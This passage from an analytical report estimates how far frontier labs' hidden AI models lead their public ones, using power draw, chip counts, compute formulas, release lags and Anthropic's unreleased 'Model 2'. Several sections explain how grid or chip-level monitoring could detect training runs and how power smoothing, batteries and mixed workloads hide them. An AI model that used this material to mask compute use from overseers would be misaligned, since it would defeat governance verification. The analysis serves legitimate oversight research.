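Another approach is to work out how much electricity the grid delivers to a site. The CIA did this for Soviet atomic plants in 1959, starting from a picture in a magazine. *The Decryption of a Picture* is Lowenhaupt's account from inside the agency's Nuclear Energy Division, which wanted to know how much enriched uranium and plutonium the Soviet Union was making. A plant's output is directly proportional to the power it consumes. Aerial photographs would have helped, but according to the CIA's *Mission to Birch Woods*, Secretary of State Dean Acheson had refused permission for a flight over the Urals in 1949.

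In August 1958 Charles Reeves, an engineer who had once controlled the flow of electricity in the Boston area, showed Lowenhaupt a photograph of the Urals power system's control room from the Soviet magazine *Ogonëk*. A board on the wall had a diagram of power stations, transmission lines and substations. Censors had taped over the names and meters, and the magazine had cropped the edges of the photograph.

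Reeves had to work out which rectangle on the board stood for which plant. He recognized a hydroelectric station near Perm because its transmission lines connected as they did in a diagram printed in a Soviet trade journal. According to Soviet publications, two high-voltage lines ran from there to a substation serving Sverdlovsk, so he could identify the rectangle where those lines ended, and then its neighbors. He took certain dots to be generators. The board showed five at one station and eight at another, the same numbers a British delegation had reported after visiting both in 1957.

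Reeves took longer to work out the missing edges. A book celebrating 40 years of electricity in the Urals described a 102-mile line from the power station at Nizhnyaya Tura "to Sverdlovsk". Reeves measured 102 miles along the railroad and found that the distance ended at Verkh Neyvinsk, where the Soviets enriched uranium. Photographs from a camera balloon recovered from the water in Iceland showed that the line bypassed the nearest industrial city. The power station therefore served only the enrichment plant and another atomic site. Reeves counted 103 references from Soviet newspapers and journals, 4 reports from visiting delegations, 11 from returned prisoners of war, and about 25 local photographs among his sources, though Lowenhaupt thinks this count may be low.

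In April 1959 Reeves estimated that the enrichment plant received 1,000 MW, plus or minus 15%, and the plutonium reactor at Kyshtym 150 MW, plus or minus 30%. He calculated these figures from the transmission lines and power stations, but not the substations, because he thought their dots represented switches, which don't indicate how much power flows through them. Three months later, photographs of the enrichment plant from a U-2 spy plane confirmed his reading of the dots and showed that his estimate for the plant was about 10% too high, within his stated margin.

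A similar inference has worked at Colossus 1, on a much smaller scale. The Federation of American Scientists judged from a satellite image that one substation was about the same size as another, for which the utility had published a planned capacity of 150 MW. The utility separately announced that it was building a substation there to supply an additional 150 MW.

The analogy with enrichment fails at the next step, from electricity to product:

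enriched uranium = energy used / energy per unit of enrichment

Analysts who know an enrichment plant's technology know roughly how much electricity it uses per unit of output, so a 10% error in their estimate of its power use leads to a 10% error in their estimate of the uranium it produces. Electricity use has no such fixed relationship to AI capability, because newer chips get far more computing from each megawatt, as at Google's Omaha site, and better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given capability. A data center can also switch from training a new model one week to answering customers' questions the next, while an enrichment plant makes one product around the clock.

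### Why training makes power draw swing

Changes in a site's power draw over time may reveal what kind of work the site is doing. In large training runs, thousands of chips work in lockstep. Each chip processes its own part of a batch of data and calculates how the model's parameters should change. The chips must then combine their results before any of them can start the next batch. They draw close to their maximum power while calculating, but their power draw can fall close to idle levels while they exchange results.

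Meta described the resulting power swings in its 2024 paper on the Llama 3 models. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, reports power readings from a large training job on H100 chips. The variation was concentrated between 0.2 and 3 hertz, or one swing every 0.3 to 5 seconds. Power also dips when the job pauses to save a copy of the model.

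The swings grow in proportion to the number of chips in the job. An H100's power falls almost instantly by 80% when it stops to communicate, according to *EasyRider* (2026). For a job on 50,000 of them, at their rated maximum of 700 watts each:

50,000 × 700 W × 0.8 = 28 MW

In principle, an outsider could work backwards from the power swings. A swing of 40 MW at a site with H100s would imply a job on at least 71,000 chips, and the time between swings would give the length of one training step. The chip count is a minimum because engineers overlap computation and communication where they can, which makes the swing smaller. This method is based on arithmetic from published figures and has not been tested.

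### Telling training from inference

Inference, the running of a finished model, uses power less regularly than training. Servers handle different requests at different times, so their peaks partly even out. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites an earlier study in which training at its peak left only about 3% of the available power unused, while inference left about 21%. *Large Loads*, a guide for grid engineers by Meier, Wright and colleagues (2026), describes the load as highly variable for training and moderately variable for inference.

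A classifier can reliably tell training from inference using the current drawn by a single chip. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo (2026) measured the current to one Nvidia H200 ten million times a second and recorded 930 five-second traces, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of computing unrelated to AI. The classifier separated training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data. The moment training updates the model's parameters was especially easy to recognize. But the measurement needs a probe at the chip's power supply, so it would suit an inspector admitted by the lab better than a distant analyst.

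For a whole data center, the evidence comes from simulation. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) describes a detector that searches the site's total power for a repeating rhythm and tracks it as the pace of training drifts. The researchers had no real data to test it on, so they generated artificial traces in which one large job, either training or inference, ran over a background of smaller ones. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025) faced the same shortage of public measurements.

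Utilities have real measurements. *Measurement Adequacy for Monitoring Data Center Oscillations* (Chatterjee, Follum et al., 2026) reproduces a load profile from an AI data center in which the cycles are plainly visible. The standard sensors on transmission grids typically report 30 or 60 times a second. They track slow swings well, including those from individual training steps, but can badly distort faster ones. In October 2024, a sensor in Texas recorded a 25 MW swing at 7.5 Hz from a large data center, while a more detailed recorder at the same location showed 50 MW at 23 Hz. At 30 reports a second, a 23 Hz swing looks like one of about 7 Hz (30 − 23).

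The Texas site was mining cryptocurrency. Data centers that do no AI work can also oscillate, usually because of faults in how their power electronics interact, so a swing alone doesn't prove that a site is training a model. Vanfretti (2026) analyzed power swings from a data center substation in Virginia that at first looked like grid instability, but longer records showed that the load itself was cycling. A utility that saw a large, steady swing every two seconds for weeks would have good reason to suspect training.

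Anyone else would need the utility's data or their own sensors. In July 2026, Ting Labs, which runs a private network of 1.4 million power-quality sensors, detected data centers in Northern Virginia switching to backup power after a line failed. The grid operator, PJM, reported a lost load of about 3,800 MW. That is more than 100 times the 28 MW swing calculated above, so the event shows only that outsiders can detect very large changes.

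### Smoothing, batteries and mixed work

Labs have a strong reason to remove the swings in power use even if they aren't trying to hide their activity. Rhythmic changes in load can damage generators and destabilize the grid, and utilities have begun to propose limits. The Texas grid operator's proposal would forbid repeated changes of more than 10 MW within five seconds, according to Chatterjee and colleagues. An unsmoothed 50,000-chip job would exceed that limit almost threefold.

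One remedy is to give chips useless calculations whenever their power would otherwise fall. Choukse and colleagues built software that does this and can hold a chip at full power while slowing training by less than 5%. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) reports that a similar program left the power pulses from training "completely mitigated" on a large working cluster. An outsider therefore can't use a flat power curve to rule out training at a site.

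Nvidia's GB200 chips have a built-in minimum power level that the operator can set as high as 90% of the chip's rating. Choukse and colleagues tested the feature on real chips with an artificial workload, but only simulated its effect on the power curve of an actual training job. Brief peaks can reach 110%, so even at the 90% setting, a 100 MW job could still swing by 20 MW. In the simulation, the feature increased the job's energy use by 10.5%, so an analyst who inferred useful computing from average power would overestimate it by about that much.

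Batteries avoid most of this waste by charging while the chips communicate and discharging while they calculate. Choukse and colleagues only simulated them, but EasyRider describes a prototype for a single rack that spreads a sudden drop over 30 seconds or more. Slow changes are harder to absorb, and smoothing the start or end of a whole run would take very large batteries. An outsider with grid data might therefore still see when a long run ends, unless the lab immediately gave the chips other work.

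Running different workloads at the same site weakens the signal without any special equipment. If ten unrelated training jobs each swing by 5 MW, their combined swing would be 50 MW if they were synchronized, but with independent timing it is typically about 5 × √10, or 16 MW, spread over several frequencies. Adding a large, steady customer load would make the swing a smaller share of the site's total power use, although a regular rhythm can remain detectable.

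Power draw doesn't show whether inference is serving paying customers or the lab's own research agents, so even a perfect detector would miss this distinction, which matters for estimating the internal frontier. Training can also look like inference, because labs train reasoning models partly by having them generate many answers and rewarding the good ones. A site that appears to only serve the public could therefore be producing the lab's next model.

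## From computing power to the capability of a model

The number of chips a lab can use limits how much arithmetic it can put into a model. Training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) in a training run, depends on four inputs:

training compute = chips × peak operations per second × utilization × time in seconds

Utilization is the share of their peak speed that the chips actually reach. They spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips, and Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to the group's database of AI models, puts typical utilization in large training runs at 30% to 50%. For 100,000 H100e at 40% utilization over 90 days, the formula gives:

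100,000 × (1.979 × 10^15) × 0.4 × (90 × 86,400) = 6.2 × 10^26 FLOP

That is slightly more than the 5 × 10^26 FLOP that Epoch AI estimates for xAI's Grok 4, which it lists as the largest known training run.

### How the errors combine

An outsider knows none of the four inputs exactly. The table changes one at a time and leaves the others as in the example.

| Input | Range | Training compute (10^26 FLOP) |
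|---|---|---|
| Chips | 71,000 to 140,000 | 4.4 to 8.6 |
| Peak speed | 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic | 3.1 to 6.2 |
| Utilization | 30% to 50% | 4.6 to 7.7 |
| Duration | 90 to 165 days | 6.2 to 11.3 |

The chip range is the factor of 1.4 from estimates based on cooling equipment. The duration range is the one Epoch AI used for OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Peak speed is uncertain because an H100 does 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast as 16-bit, and labs don't always disclose which they use. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumed 16-bit unless the developer had stated otherwise.

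If every input were at its low end, the run would come to 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP, and at the high ends to 2.0 × 10^27, twelve times as much. Independent errors rarely all point the same way. They combine as:

total factor = exp(√((ln f₁)² + (ln f₂)² + ...))

Here each f is the factor by which one input could be off in either direction. The four ranges correspond to factors of 1.40, 1.41, 1.29 and 1.35, which combine to 1.9. The likely range is therefore about 3 × 10^26 to 11 × 10^26.

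Utilization is harder to guess for reasoning models. In one stage of their training they write many answers, and chips generate text much less efficiently than they process it in ordinary training. Denain and Wu assume 5% to 20% utilization for this stage in their main text, but 1% to 10% in their appendix. At 10%, the example run would produce only 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP.

A second method counts the operations directly and needs no assumption about utilization:

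training compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the pieces of words that a language model reads. For each token, every parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition, and learning from the token takes four more operations, for a total of six. For models that use only some of their parameters at a time, analysts count only the active ones. Epoch AI prefers to estimate compute by counting operations, but the leading labs don't publish the figures this requires. It can also estimate a model's compute by comparing its benchmark scores with those of models whose compute is known. This doesn't work for a hidden model, which has no public scores.

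Epoch AI sorts its estimates of training compute into three classes, whose 90% intervals extend a factor of 3, 10 or 31 in either direction. GPT-4 is in the widest class because its estimate depends on secondhand reports. Newer models are less well documented. In *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, Ritchie (2026) found that companies had not reported training compute for any of the leading models, and that almost none from the past year had even a rough outside estimate.

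### How labs divide their chips

The example assumed that 100,000 chips worked on a single training run for three months. An analyst who knows only how many chips a lab has must guess how the lab divides them among training runs, experiments, customers and internal inference (running models for the lab's own staff and research agents).

The best-documented case is OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI started from press reports about documents that OpenAI showed investors that September, so the figures for the last quarter were projections. OpenAI's computing bill included $3 billion for training and $1.8 billion for inference. The accounts showed another $1 billion for research, an expense spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, which would put OpenAI's 2024 spending at $2 billion for research computing and $5 billion for research and development (R&D) as a whole.

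Epoch AI then estimated what OpenAI had paid for final training runs, which produced the released versions of its models. To allow for the delay between training and release, it counted models released or announced up to the end of March 2025. GPT-4.5 was probably the most expensive. Epoch AI assumed that, to train it, OpenAI had rented 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 an hour. Multiplying the low ends gives $130 million and the high ends $1.2 billion, with a geometric midpoint of about $390 million. The final runs together cost about $500 million, a tenth of the R&D total.

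The other nine tenths went to experiments, synthetic training data and other research. They would also include the training of any model OpenAI finished but never announced, since Epoch AI counted only models it knew about. So the small share for final training runs doesn't show that OpenAI had no large hidden model.

Two Chinese labs, MiniMax and Z.ai, had similar proportions. Both disclosed their R&D computing costs when they sold shares in Hong Kong, and Denain and Wu estimated that final runs took 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million and 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million. Final runs probably perform a larger share of the arithmetic than these shares of spending suggest, because experiments leave chips idle more often when jobs fail and researchers stop to debug them.

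Newer figures are less detailed. OpenAI divided its 2025 computing about equally between R&D and inference, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Anthropic leaned more toward research that year, reportedly spending $4.1 billion on training, about 60% of its $6.8 billion in cloud computing costs, according to press reports collected by Epoch AI. OpenAI's total depends on whether it includes the computing Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Microsoft uses up to a quarter as much computing power for this as OpenAI uses directly, and OpenAI's figures probably exclude it.

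The compute used for final runs depends heavily on these shares. At the end of 2025 OpenAI had about 1.74 million H100e, which could perform 4.4 × 10^28 FLOP in a year at 40% utilization. If half of that goes to R&D and a tenth of the R&D compute goes to final runs, the final runs use 2.2 × 10^27 FLOP. At MiniMax's share they would use 4.9 × 10^27 FLOP. If OpenAI instead used the whole fleet for one 90-day run, that run would use 1.1 × 10^28 FLOP, about 21 times the estimate for Grok 4.

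The split between training and serving customers can also change quickly. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) cites a source who said that Anthropic schedules training around peak hours to save money, so the same chips may serve customers in the afternoon and train a model at night. Forlini reports that Anthropic has software that distributes its work among all the makes of chip it uses, so we can't infer a chip's use from its type either.

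Internal inference is probably the hardest share to estimate, because the published breakdowns don't list it separately. It may be growing fast, since Stewart, in the October 8, 2026 issue of *The Epoch Brief*, described OpenAI's internal spending on AI coding as "soaring". Counting chips also understates what research agents can do with their share. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6 times. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, recommend that outside groups make the distribution of computing one of the first things they try to estimate.

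### From compute to test scores

When a lab trains a series of models in the same way with more and more compute, their error in predicting text falls along a smooth curve. A common form of this scaling law is:

error = E + A / C^α

C is the training compute, E is the error that no amount of compute removes, and A and α are constants that the lab fits to its smaller runs. If α were 0.05, a value made up for illustration, ten times the compute would remove 11% of the error above E. A lab can use such a curve to predict how a large run will turn out before paying for it. Outsiders don't know the constants, and a model that predicts text with less error isn't reliably better at tasks.

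*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) relates compute directly to test scores, without using prediction error as an intermediate step. The researchers collected results on six benchmarks for about 5,000 models and tested another 2,000 themselves. Many were variants of the same base model that different developers had post-trained (for example, to follow instructions). For each level of compute, the researchers estimated the score that only the top 2% of models exceeded. They used this threshold instead of the highest score because a few models had unusually high scores that others could not be expected to match.

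The limit follows an S-shaped curve as compute grows. At 10^24 FLOP, it is 83% on a test of following instructions, 54% on hard mathematics problems and 42% on graduate-level science questions. Zhang and colleagues tested whether the curves hold over time by fitting them to one period's models and checking them against the next period's. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models above the limit stayed within two percentage points of the intended 2%. In mathematics, newer models kept exceeding the old limit at the same compute.

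Below the limit, models with similar compute differ substantially. Among models without post-training, one with more compute sometimes scores lower than one with less. A flat line that ignored compute predicted the next period's limit with an error only about a quarter larger than that of the S-shaped curve.

For a leading lab, the limit is a better guide than the average, since such a lab presumably trains its models about as well as anyone. But the main curves are based on models that anyone can download, and they include only the compute used to train the base model. Applying them to a hidden model trained with 6 × 10^26 FLOP and a long reasoning stage means extrapolating far beyond the 10^24 FLOP in the example, and to a kind of training that the compute figure doesn't include.

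### How fast algorithms improve

The mathematics results show why the date of a training run matters as well as its size. Researchers find better ways to train, so the same compute buys more capability each year. Effective compute adjusts for this:

effective compute = training compute × gain in algorithmic efficiency

Models with equal effective compute are supposed to be equally capable. Suppose a lab trained its public model a year ago with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and has now used 6 × 10^26 FLOP for a hidden one. The hidden model has 9 times the effective compute if algorithms became 3 times as efficient in between, and 48 times if they became 16 times as efficient.

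There is evidence for both rates. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), which covers models from 2012 to 2023, found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, or fell nearly threefold a year. The 95% interval is 5 to 14 months, or 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year. That study measured only the first stage of training. Another method, which also captures improvements in post-training, tracks the least training compute used by any model to reach each level of capability. For models from 2023 to 2025, the median fall across levels is 16-fold a year, and a weighted average is almost 60-fold. Individual levels range from 2-fold to nearly 30,000-fold, so neither figure is very reliable.

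The faster figures describe how quickly other labs catch up with an existing capability. A lab that is behind knows what is possible, can read what others have published, and can train on a stronger model's answers. Denain and Wu mention Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude for this purpose. A lab at the frontier has no stronger public model to copy, so an analyst who applied the catch-up rate to its hidden model would probably overestimate that model's capability. Later models may also look more efficient than they are because developers tuned them to the benchmarks.

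Training compute is also becoming a less complete measure of the computing power a lab uses to produce an answer. A reasoning model can do better by working longer on a problem, and a lab can let its own staff run the model for far longer than it could afford to offer customers. Outsiders who test the public version may therefore underestimate what the same model can do inside the lab.

### DeepSeek V3 and R1

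In January 2025 many investors decided that computing power mattered much less than they had thought. The Chinese lab DeepSeek had released its language model V3 in December, and on January 20 it released R1, a reasoning model built on V3 that rivaled OpenAI's o1 on several benchmarks. DeepSeek's technical report put the cost of training V3 at $5.6 million. On January 27, Nvidia's shares fell 17%.

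The published figure was plausible. DeepSeek reported 2.79 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, and assumed a rental price of $2 an hour. V3 has 37 billion active parameters and read 14.8 trillion tokens, so counting operations gives:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) = 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

At their 16-bit peak, the chips could have performed 9.9 × 10^24 operations in the reported time. The implied utilization is 33%, well within the usual range. (DeepSeek did much of the work in 8-bit arithmetic, and measured against that higher peak the figure is half as large.)

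But the $5.6 million covered only the final run. DeepSeek's report said the figure excluded earlier research and experiments, yet commentators compared it with other companies' entire budgets. If V3's final run took 10% to 23% of R&D computing costs, as at the three companies above, the full computing cost behind V3 was roughly $25 million to $58 million. The $294,000 that DeepSeek later reported for R1 covered only the additional training on top of V3.

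Outsiders also disagreed about how many chips DeepSeek had. The V3 run used 2,048. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, claimed that it had about 50,000 H100s. SemiAnalysis also estimated about 50,000 chips of that generation, but thought they were a mix of H100s, H800s and the much weaker H20s. If that count is right, training V3 took 0.6% of the chip-hours available in a year, and outsiders could infer almost nothing about the size of the fleet from that run.

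V3 performed about as well as GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released seven months earlier. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4o's training took 1 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^25 FLOP, or 3 to 15 times what V3 used. At catch-up rates of 16 to 60 times a year, the compute needed to match GPT-4o would fall by a factor of 5 to 11 in seven months. V3 was therefore roughly as efficient as the trend predicted, and the investors had mistaken ordinary progress for a break from the trend. An analyst in a foreign government who judged DeepSeek by the size of its training run, without allowing for better algorithms, would have made the opposite mistake and placed V3 well behind GPT-4o.

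### What compute predicts about a hidden model

A lab's computing power strictly limits the size of its training runs, but it limits capability much less tightly. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open models able to run on a single consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less. A small fleet of chips is therefore better evidence against a hidden lead over everyone else than against high capability. Epoch AI thinks ideas borrowed from competitors probably can't make up for a tenfold difference in compute, partly because a lab that learns of a new method still needs perhaps three months for a new training run.

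Among labs with large fleets, the ranking by computing power is a poor guide to the ranking by capability. Epoch AI's central estimates for the end of 2025 gave OpenAI 1.74 million H100e, Google DeepMind 1.58 million and Anthropic 1.19 million. Eleven months later Anthropic, which had started with the least of the three, had the highest public score on the ECI. It had been adding computing power faster, though. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that its spending grew fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI.

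Compute works better for comparing a hidden model with the same lab's latest public one, because the two share most of their methods. Suppose a hypothetical lab gained 24 ECI points in a year while its training compute grew fivefold, roughly the pace that Epoch AI finds for frontier models. If its algorithms also became 3 times as efficient that year, its effective compute (training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) grew 15-fold. Each tenfold increase in effective compute then adds 24 / log₁₀(15), or about 20 points. If the algorithms became 16 times as efficient, effective compute grew 80-fold and each tenfold increase adds about 13 points. The table shows the predicted lead, in points, of a hidden model that the lab finished three months after training its public one.

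| Compute of the hidden run | Algorithms 3× better per year | Algorithms 16× better per year |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the public model | 2 | 4 |
| 3 times as much | 12 | 10 |
| 9 times as much | 22 | 16 |

The two columns are fairly close because a faster rate of algorithmic progress also means that each tenfold increase was worth less in the past. The size of the run affects the estimate far more. An analyst who starts from a recent public model can therefore make a reasonable central estimate if the lab hasn't changed its training method and the analyst has some idea how many chips it assigned to the run. If the analyst knows only the size of the fleet, the estimate for this lab could be anywhere from 2 to 22 points.

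## The time between a model's training and its release

How far ahead a hidden model is also depends on how long the lab has had it. Every public model was once a hidden one, and for some of them the developer has revealed when training ended or when its staff began using the model. An analyst can measure these past release lags, assume that the current lag is similar, and multiply it by the pace at which the lab's models improve:

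gap = pace × lag

If capability grows by 15 ECI points a year, a four-month lag between training and release puts released models 15 × 4/12 = 5 points behind internal ones. At 24 points a year, the gap is 8 points.

The result is an average over time, because labs improve their models in steps. Suppose a lab finishes a new model every six months, each 7.5 points better than the last, and releases it four months later. The lab then has a model 7.5 points ahead of its public one for four months out of every six and nothing better for the other two, so the average gap is 7.5 × 4/6 = 5 points. An analyst who knows this schedule can estimate the current gap more accurately from the date of the last release. The gap is probably small if the last release was a week ago, and probably the full 7.5 points if it was five months ago. Real labs also keep experimental and partly trained versions, so the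 gap may never reach zero.

### Known release lags

The dates that labs have revealed mark different events, so the table gives a starting point and an end point for each case.

| Model | Starting point | End point | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Training finished, August 2022 | Public release, March 14, 2023 | About 7 months |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Training, January to April 2024 | Public release, June 20, 2024 | 2 to 5 months |
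| o3 | Announcement, December 20, 2024 | Public release, April 16, 2025 | 4 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | First internal use, late February 2026 | Limited release, April 7, 2026 | 6 weeks |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI slows the release, August 2026 | Public by November 9, 2026 | Under 3 months, plus the time before August |

Even GPT-4's lag depends on what counts as its release. On the day OpenAI released the model, Microsoft revealed that its Bing chatbot had been running an early version for five weeks. Members of the public had therefore been using GPT-4 without knowing it, and the lag is about six months if measured to the start of that use.

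Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in late January 2025 that the company had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet 9 to 12 months earlier, which places the training between about late January and late April 2024.

OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and released it in April 2025. It must have had the model for some time before the announcement, so the gap between training and release was at least four months. The released version also differed from the announced one. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a test of abstract puzzles, measured about 76% for the December version and 53% for the April version at its medium setting. Customers may therefore have waited longer than four months for the capability OpenAI showed in December.

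### Mythos Preview and Astra

Anthropic staff had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in late February 2026. According to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), dated April 7, the company deployed the model internally before offering it to a small set of customers as a research preview. By then, staff were using it heavily for coding, data generation and other work that it did largely on its own. It was further ahead of its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, than earlier models had been of theirs.

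Anthropic had called Mythos too dangerous for the general public, according to Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026). On May 28 it announced that better safeguards would let it offer models of that level to all customers in the coming weeks. The same day it released Claude Opus 4.8, which was no more capable than Anthropic's best model, according to the Opus 4.8 *System Card* (2026). An outsider who judged Anthropic's best technology by this release would have been seven weeks behind a few favored customers and three months behind the company's staff.

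Anthropic released a newer model, Claude Fable 5, for general use. Anthropic (2026) describes it and Claude Mythos 5, which is for trusted partners, as two configurations of the same model. Anthropic was correcting their documentation by June 25, so it launched them between May 29 and that date, three to four months after its staff first used Mythos Preview. The lag for this level of capability was therefore six weeks for a few customers and more than twice as long for everyone else.

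OpenAI slowed Astra's release because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity in its framework for dangerous capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. Astra must have been public by November 9, when Anthropic's Fable 5.2 took the ECI record from it. Outsiders can't tell how long the slowdown delayed Astra because they don't know when OpenAI originally planned to launch it. The full lag between training and release could be almost any length, since the training date is also unknown.

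### Whether lags are lengthening

The five cases show no clear trend toward longer lags. If anything, the time from a working model to general access fell, from about seven months for GPT-4 to three or four months for Mythos-level capability. But two cases from two companies are weak evidence, and the periods start at different stages. OpenAI had already finished training GPT-4 at the start of the seven months, while the Mythos period starts when Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview.

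A shorter lag doesn't necessarily mean a smaller gap. A lag of seven months at 15 points a year and a lag of three and a half months at 30 points a year both produce a gap of 8.75 points. The pace of progress may be changing because AI now does part of the research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's models of July 2026 had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold, which concerns a doubling of that pace.

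Lags may be longer from late 2026 on. Labs now often give selected partners access to models before releasing them publicly, and they also face a voluntary federal review. OpenAI has also adopted safety requirements that it says could slow its releases.

However, only some delays widen the internal-public gap. If a lab postpones a release but keeps developing at a pace of 24 points a year, each month of delay adds two points to the gap. If it also pauses development, the gap stays the same. OpenAI did some of both in August 2026, when it slowed Astra's release and paused some other model work. Anthropic has delayed pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training, to improve security for a recent model. Delaying pre-training delays the internal frontier as well as the release, so adding that delay to the release lag would overestimate the gap.

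### Model 2

In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a model that has no release lag because the company doesn't plan to release it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on August 14, assesses the models the company had on July 15, two of which were unreleased. Model 1 was broadly similar to Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, and Anthropic didn't expect to use it widely even internally. Model 2 was Anthropic's most capable model. According to a passage quoted in *making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a commentary on the report, Model 2 was slightly more capable than Mythos 5 overall, though worse in some areas.

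Anthropic's staff used Model 2 and Mythos 5 "heavily" for coding, data generation and agentic work, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*. Anthropic told Axios that Model 2 was one of many exploratory versions that it routinely trains and evaluates without intending to release them. Model 2 may have begun that way, but "exploratory" is an odd description of a model that staff use heavily.

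Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*, suggests other reasons Anthropic may have kept Model 2 internal. The company may have specialized it for internal tasks, judged it too dangerous to sell, or worried that it would speed up competitors. Weak demand may also have contributed. 吕 (2026), in *国产模型紧追，Anthropic IPO前“自曝”新模型与安全事故* for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, cites data from the payments company Ramp showing that Fable 5 accounted for only 11.4% of business spending on Anthropic's models. If few customers pay for the best public model, Anthropic would gain little by selling a slightly better one.

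Anthropic measured Model 2's lead with the AECI and CoBench. The AECI is Anthropic's own version of the ECI, and a correction to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview distinguishes it from Epoch AI's public leaderboard. Model 2 scored about 1.5 points higher than Mythos 5 on the AECI. CoBench uses 449 real research and development problems from inside Anthropic to test how well a model could substitute for the company's researchers.

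| | CoBench score |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 50.3% |
| Mythos Preview | 54.8% |
| Model 2 | 62.8% |
| Anthropic's minimum for replacing its technical staff | 85% |

Mowshowitz and 吕 report the same AECI lead and the same three model scores. The lead is also close to the 1.6 to 1.7 points that dprkay read off METR's later chart. 吕 adds that Anthropic had limited data for the AECI comparison and gave it a wide margin of error.

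### Why the gap depends on the measure

Model 2's lead on the AECI was very short. Mowshowitz equates 1.5 points with about a month of progress, which implies a pace of 18 points a year, while dprkay used 29. Anthropic published the report 30 days after the date it covers, a delay at least as long as the lead itself.

The CoBench result looks far more impressive. Model 2 scored 12.5 percentage points higher than Mythos 5, which covers 36% of the distance from Mythos 5's score to the 85% mark. Chance is an unlikely explanation. For a test with n problems and a score p, the standard error is:

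√(p(1 − p) / n)

With 449 problems, the standard error is about 2.4 percentage points for Mythos 5's score and 2.3 for Model 2's. The standard error of the difference between them is about 3.3 points, and the increase is 3.8 times that. Mythos 5 scored 4.5 points below Mythos Preview, but this gap is only 1.4 times its standard error, so those two models may be equally good at this work.

But percentage points on one test and points on the index are different units. The S-shaped curve behind the ECI can convert one to the other:

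difference in capability = [ln(0.628 / 0.372) − ln(0.503 / 0.497)] / a = 0.51 / a

Model 2's lead on CoBench would equal 2.6 index points if the slope a were 0.2 per point, the invented value used earlier, and 5.1 if it were 0.1. The CoBench scores were in the middle of the range, where a small gain in capability changes the score most. The two results may therefore be much closer than they look when stated as 1.5 points and 12.5 points.

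Some of the difference is probably real. Mowshowitz guesses that Anthropic didn't give Model 2 the full set of general skills because the model had a narrower purpose. A model like that would do better on research problems than on an index of many general benchmarks. Older tests may also have missed part of its improvement. Anthropic said that its most concrete task-based evaluations no longer detect gains in capability, which made it less confident in its assessment of Model 2.

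Mowshowitz goes further and presumes that, for internal purposes, Model 2 was several releases ahead. The evidence is Anthropic's statement that the improvement was smaller than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, which had been worth several ordinary releases. But that comparison gives only an upper limit, so an improvement worth one ordinary release would also fit.

The AECI is the better starting point for comparing Anthropic's general capability with a competitor's, while CoBench is a better indicator of how fast Anthropic's own research might go. A rival government that knew only the AECI figure could reasonably dismiss Model 2 as a month of progress and overlook a substantial improvement in the work that produces the next model.

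Model 2 also allows a rough test of the gap formula. At a pace of 18 to 29 points a year, the formula predicts a gap of 2.1 to 3.3 points if the lag is Mythos Preview's six weeks, and 5.3 to 8.5 points if it is the three and a half months that the general public waited. The shorter lag comes much closer to the measured gap of 1.5 points. But Fable 5 had been public for only three to seven weeks on July 15, and a gap that rises and falls with each release should be below its average so soon after one. The test is also weak because the 1.5-point measurement has a wide error.

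Anthropic also had a financial motive to mention a stronger hidden model. 吕 sees the disclosure, made shortly before Anthropic sold shares to the public, as a signal to investors that the company was still at the frontier. Exaggeration seems unlikely, since the disclosed lead was only 1.5 points. The incentive matters more for the timing of such disclosures. Anthropic publishes these reports every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). At 24 points a year, Anthropic could add 6 to 12 points between reports.

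### What employees told Axios in November

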